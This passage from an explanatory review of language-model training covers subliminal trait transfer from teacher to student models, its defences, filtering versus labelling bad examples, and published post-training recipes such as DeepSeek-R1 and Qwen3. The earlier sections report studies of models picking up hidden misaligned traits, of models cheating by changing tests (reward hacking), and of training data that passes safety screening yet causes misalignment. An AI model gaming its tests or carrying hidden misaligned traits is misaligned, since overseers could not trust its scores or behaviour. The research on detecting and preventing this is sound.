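| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

The contrast was sharper for a harmful trait. When a Qwen teacher was told to be malicious, 45.2% of a Qwen student's replies were misaligned, meaning they went against what developers want from a model. The rate was below 0.5% for Llama and Gemma students. But a shared base model was not enough to pass on the trait, since a Llama student of a malicious Llama teacher gave misaligned replies less than 1% of the time. It may not always be necessary either. Liu and colleagues cite work by Dang, Xie and Younis in which unsafe behaviour passed between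 model families through filtered records of agents' actions.

Better filters may not solve the problem. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) removed from the numbers a statistical pattern that revealed the teacher's trait, but this did not detectably reduce how strongly the student picked up the trait.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small add-on to the model, but not when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the wording of the *system prompt*, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals. With Qwen's usual system prompt, the rate was 0.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that numbers are an unreliable way to pass on a trait, although they could not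 examine the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues had used for OpenAI's models.

A student forgets less of its other skills when it is trained on data close to its own output, and the closest data often come from another version of the same model. But a teacher that shares the student's base model is also the most likely to pass on a hidden trait.

Developers can try to control the training instead of the data. Liu and colleagues penalised the student for moving in the direction associated with a known trait, which cut misaligned replies from 29.5% to 6.4% in one setting. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use a method that works even when the trait is unknown. They fine-tune on several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task, and look for the parameter change that all of them produce. This change corresponds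 to the trait because the trait is what the datasets have in common. Removing that change suppresses the trait with little effect on the tasks.

Data other than numbers can also carry hidden influence. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### When to drop bad examples and when to label them

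Dropping bad examples works well when someone can recognise them. Khalifa and colleagues removed about 190 cheating solutions from their data by checking whether each solution reached the target, then repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model honestly solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy they tried. Prompts that forbade changing the tests also reduced cheating, but honest success fell to about 40% with a mild prompt and to zero with a strict one. Penalising detected cheating worked better than the prompts, but it required a detector throughout reinforcement learning, while the filter needed a reliable check only once.

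Filtering can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from their models' pretraining data. The models kept their other abilities and resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards, though they could still use such information when it appeared in their prompt. Adding warning labels to the text instead would not have worked, because the labelled text would still contain the information.

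Keeping bad examples without a label is usually the worst choice. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), one model was first trained on solutions that followed varied, sensible approaches but ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it did worse on all six tests than a model that had skipped this initial training.

Wrong solutions can be useful in training if they are labelled as wrong. In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added a note to each training prompt stating whether the solution that followed was right or wrong. Agents trained on both kinds did better than agents trained only on right solutions. The benefit of using flawed solutions can be small, however. Zhang trained a model to prefer solutions that passed the step checks over those that reached the right answer but failed the checks,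 and accuracy rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%.

Toxic text is another case where keeping bad data can help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added posts from a toxic forum to a small model's pretraining data. The model formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress toxic output later without much damage to its other abilities. The posts had no labels, so the benefit depended on this later suppression.

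A prompt can also serve as a label. In *inoculation prompting*, developers ask for the bad behaviour during training and leave out the request when they use the model. The student can then learn to behave badly when asked, rather than as a general habit. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirmed that reward hacking learned in reinforcement learning can lead to broader misalignment, and that inoculation prompting reduces this. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation prompting nearly eliminated cheating once the request was gone, but preserved honest performance less well than filtering did.

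The experiment by Azarbal and colleagues shows the same mechanism in reverse. Their prompt encouraged hacking, which explained why the solutions discussed the tests so much. Training on those solutions reduced hacking when the prompt was included, but increased it in GPT-4o-mini when the prompt was left out.

Dropping examples is therefore better when they contain information that a model should not have, or when a reliable check can find the bad behaviour and enough good examples remain. Labelling makes more sense when the model will have to recognise the bad behaviour, or when a failed attempt contains useful steps. The label has to be correct, so it can't rely on the check that the bad examples passed. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, an outcome label would have marked the cheats as good. For traits hidden in number sequences, a developer has no bad examples to pick out, and the simplest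 precaution is to use a teacher with a different base model from the student's.

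## Published training recipes: how developers combine the two kinds of data

Developers of large language models use both demonstrations and the model's own attempts, usually in much the same order. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of mostly human text, which amounts to behaviour cloning. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of worked answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before using reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Many also filter those attempts to make new fine-tuning data, and then use the finished model to train other models.

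### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher in several of the language-model experiments described earlier. Its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, published the recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded right answers and the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work.

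DeepSeek left demonstrations out of R1-Zero's training because it suspected they would limit what the model tried. Solutions written by people often omit the checking and rethinking that led to them. But R1-Zero started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of maths and code, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with no prior training. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in that data contained answers from OpenAI's models.

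R1-Zero was also hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was poor at following instructions. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, from the same base model in four stages:

1. **Starting examples.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems. A filter kept those that were readable and had the right answer. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote them in a more natural style, and people checked the results. The base model then trained on these examples.
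2. **Reinforcement learning.** The rewards were similar to R1-Zero's, with an extra one for keeping to a single language.
3. **Filtered attempts.** The model from stage 2 wrote several solutions to each of a larger set of problems. DeepSeek kept only correct ones and removed any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. This left about 600,000 solutions. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the whole set.
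4. **More reinforcement learning.** This stage also rewarded answers that other models judged helpful and harmless.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
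| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The model trained on the starting examples was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but much worse at maths. DeepSeek attributes the lower maths score to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the score most of the way to R1-Zero's.

R1-Zero still beat the finished R1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%), and on problems from a Chinese maths olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%). Making the reasoning readable may have done lasting harm to R1's performance. But R1-Zero also used about two and a half times as much computing time (101,000 GPU hours against 41,000), so it's unclear from the scores which difference explains the gap.

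In stage 3, a fresh model that copied the stage 2 model's successes scored four points higher on AIME than the stage 2 model. This fits the theory of filtering one's own attempts, but the evidence is weak because the MATH-500 score fell by half a point and the fresh model also trained on the 200,000 other examples.

The stage 3 examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, or roughly one for every 3,400 tokens of pretraining. Producing DeepSeek's fine-tuning data took only 5,000 GPU hours, much less than training a model that could write good solutions.

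DeepSeek used the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 steps. When it trained the model against the helpfulness judge for longer, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

### Copying or practising on a smaller model

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model does better by copying a strong one or by practising. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, with no reinforcement learning. Another copy had reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, which came to over 5 million attempts:

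| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Copying DeepSeek's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Copying gave better results on every test. However, the comparison leaves out the cost of training the much larger model that wrote the solutions, which favours copying because a developer without such a model would have to pay for one. DeepSeek concludes that this kind of copying, called distillation, is economical, but that going beyond what people can do may still require larger models and more reinforcement learning.

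DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on its own small models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But with reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions. What a model learned in pretraining may therefore matter as much as its size.

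The developers of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from a larger model's answers (off-policy distillation). From that point, one copy practised maths and programming problems with reinforcement learning, while another learned by on-policy distillation from a larger model:

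| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, at least one of 64 attempts right | AIME 2025 | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | None |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation improved AIME 2024 scores more than reinforcement learning did, with about a tenth of the computing time. It took about 93 GPU hours for each percentage point gained, compared with about 1,420 for reinforcement learning. These figures exclude the computing time needed to train the teacher.

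*Qwen3 Technical Report* adds that distillation expanded the range of problems the student could solve, because distillation raised the student's score with 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. But the AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is a single problem, and the score on AIME 2025 also rose by one problem.

The Qwen team did not test a third option, continuing to copy the larger model's answers. Thinking Machines Lab later replicated the work but only extrapolated the result for that option.

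### Training specialists and combining them

Later training stages can undo some of what a model gained in earlier ones. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 83.8% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Two later stages raised its score for following instructions from 73.0% to 85.0%, but its AIME score fell to 81.4%.

Several developers now train a separate specialist for each kind of task and then teach one student from all of them. The Chinese company Xiaomi describes this approach in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). After fine-tuning on millions of answers from its own earlier specialists, Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train teachers for areas such as maths, programming and web search. The student then learned from them by on-policy distillation, with each teacher scoring attempts in its own area. Xiaomi compared the student with the best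 teacher on 12 tests, including these four:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched or beat the best teacher on eight of the 12 tests, so Xiaomi overstates the result when it says the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every area. In web search, the student closed less than a third of its gap to the teacher. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student's earlier version, and the student got worse.

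*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes using on-policy distillation for a different purpose, to recover skills the model had lost during training. Z.ai trained GLM-5 with SFT and then three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, for long tasks with tools and for general conversation. It finished with on-policy distillation, using saved versions of the model from earlier stages as teachers.

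GLM-5 made 32 attempts at each question during reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In the final stage, it made only one attempt per question, and the teacher's scores replaced the comparison between attempts.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs substantially from DeepSeek's R1 recipe. Each specialist model still gets SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but on-policy distillation entirely replaces the later stage that used reinforcement learning to train one model on all kinds of tasks together.

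Reports from the second half of 2026 mostly use the same parts in different orders:

- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two specialists, one for long tasks and one for alignment. Each gets a short round of SFT, mainly to learn answer formats and how to call tools, and then reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation combines them.
- *Micius-Flash* (2026) has four specialist teachers. The student writes the attempts, but the loss is a forward KL divergence based on the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens. The student can therefore learn about a token that it did not choose itself.
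- *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts on-policy distillation from a larger model between SFT and reinforcement learning. According to its developers, this consistently gave better final results than going straight from one to the other.
- *K2-Horizon* (2026) combines the specialists for its largest model without a teacher, by merging their parameters and then applying a targeted round of SFT.
- *Limite 1B* (2026) alternates SFT and reinforcement learning. Its developers found that SFT added new abilities but pulled the model away from its usual behaviour, so they averaged the parameters from before and after.

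Developers disagree most about how much SFT to do. The Qwen team advises using as few SFT examples and training steps as possible before reinforcement learning, to leave the model room to explore. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe with eight stages, argues instead that SFT is "not merely a warm-up" and sets the minimum performance for the later stages.

*Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the SFT stage can still be large. The model trained on 5.27 million examples in SFT. Its specialists then made about 3.1 million attempts in reinforcement learning, on only about 76,000 different prompts. The final distillation used about 51,000 attempts.

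At the other extreme, Xiaomi has greatly expanded reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training on 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step, so two steps use more tokens than all 800,000 of DeepSeek's examples combined.

### The filters developers describe

Developers filter questions as well as answers. For its first round of SFT, the Qwen team removed questions that an older model could answer without reasoning. It then chose 3,995 problems for reinforcement learning that were new to the model and as hard as possible while still being learnable.

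Z.ai picked maths and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved, but that stronger models from OpenAI and Google could solve. The second condition helps exclude problems that are impossible or have a wrong reference answer. Hard problems also become more useful with 32 attempts at each. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 28% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, compared with 8% in eight.

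Filters on answers usually go beyond the outcome. The Qwen team removed answers from the first SFT set if they:

- were wrong
- repeated themselves substantially
- appeared to be guesses
- had a summary that didn't match the reasoning
- mixed languages or changed style
- looked too similar to questions reserved for testing

The third and fourth checks can catch some of the lucky or unsound solutions that an outcome filter keeps. DeepSeek's filter for R1 checked correctness and readability, so a readable solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning could pass. DeepSeek had tried to train a model to evaluate individual steps, but found it hard to define a step and decide whether it was correct. It also expected the student to learn to exploit that model.

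When a successful attempt contains mistakes, Z.ai keeps them in GLM-5's training text but masks them in the loss, so that the model learns to recover from an error without learning to make it. In *Turing LLM Post-Training*, a teacher corrects wrong answers, and the corrected versions become SFT examples. Physical Intelligence keeps bad actions in the training data for its robot model π\*0.6 and labels them as bad.

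In reinforcement learning on long tasks, Z.ai drops attempts that began under too old a version of the model, because they are too far off-policy. It also drops attempts that failed because the test computer crashed, since those failures don't reflect the model's choices. Lucky successes are harder to identify than crashes.

An expert's successful method may not work for the student, as with the rally driver's line, and the filters for R1, Qwen3 and GLM-5 don't directly test for this. But the recipes reduce the problem by taking much of their SFT data from the model itself or a close relative. For example, Qwen3's second round of SFT used reasoning the model had written itself, to avoid damaging what it had learned from practice. Reinforcement learning after SFT can also make the student less likely to use a copied method that fails for it.

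### Comparing practice with the controlled experiments

Published recipes are good evidence of which methods developers found worth the resources. DeepSeek spent more than two thirds of the computing time it reports for R1 on R1-Zero, whose main use in the recipe was to supply starting examples. Several companies have adopted on-policy distillation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so it evidently works at that scale.

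A recipe is much weaker evidence about why a model improved, because developers change several things between stages and seldom train a second model to isolate the effect of one change. A method's popularity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because developers learn from one another. For instance, the reports on MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 both cite the essay by Thinking Machines Lab.

Most reports also leave out what failed. DeepSeek describes some of its failures, including the step judge and an attempt to improve its model with the kind of search that AlphaGo Zero used. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a network to evaluate them well enough. The developers of the strongest closed models publish little about their training data, so their recipes may differ from all of these.

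The recipes often agree with controlled experiments where the two overlap. Beam's developers use SFT largely to teach formats, a step that Chu, Zhai and colleagues found necessary before reinforcement learning. Z.ai masks mistakes, which fits Lauffer and colleagues' finding that their larger coding agent lost most of its improvement without masking. The averaging in *Limite 1B* addresses the drift from earlier behaviour that Shenfeld and colleagues measured after SFT.

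DeepSeek trained six students, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples, although the experiments by Li, Yue and colleagues suggest that the smallest would have learned more from shorter solutions. That student still scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times the score of GPT-4o, a much more expensive model. The result is consistent with those experiments, because DeepSeek did not try short solutions and its smallest student was a maths specialist, which may cope better with long ones.

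Experiments also haven't established that on-policy distillation is better than plain SFT for combining specialists. The specialists usually come from the same base model as the student, and Zhang, Gai and colleagues saw no advantage over plain SFT in that case. However, they tested only one teacher at a time, and a student with several teachers may be harder to train without losing skills. To settle this, a developer would have to train a second student on the specialists' filtered answers and compare it with the first. Xiaomi mentions that alternative but doesn't publish scores for it.

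Subliminal learning may also be more likely when the specialists and the student share a base model. If one specialist learned to exploit its grader during reinforcement learning, the student might pick up the tendency even from that specialist's harmless-looking attempts, and scores on maths and programming tests would not reveal it.
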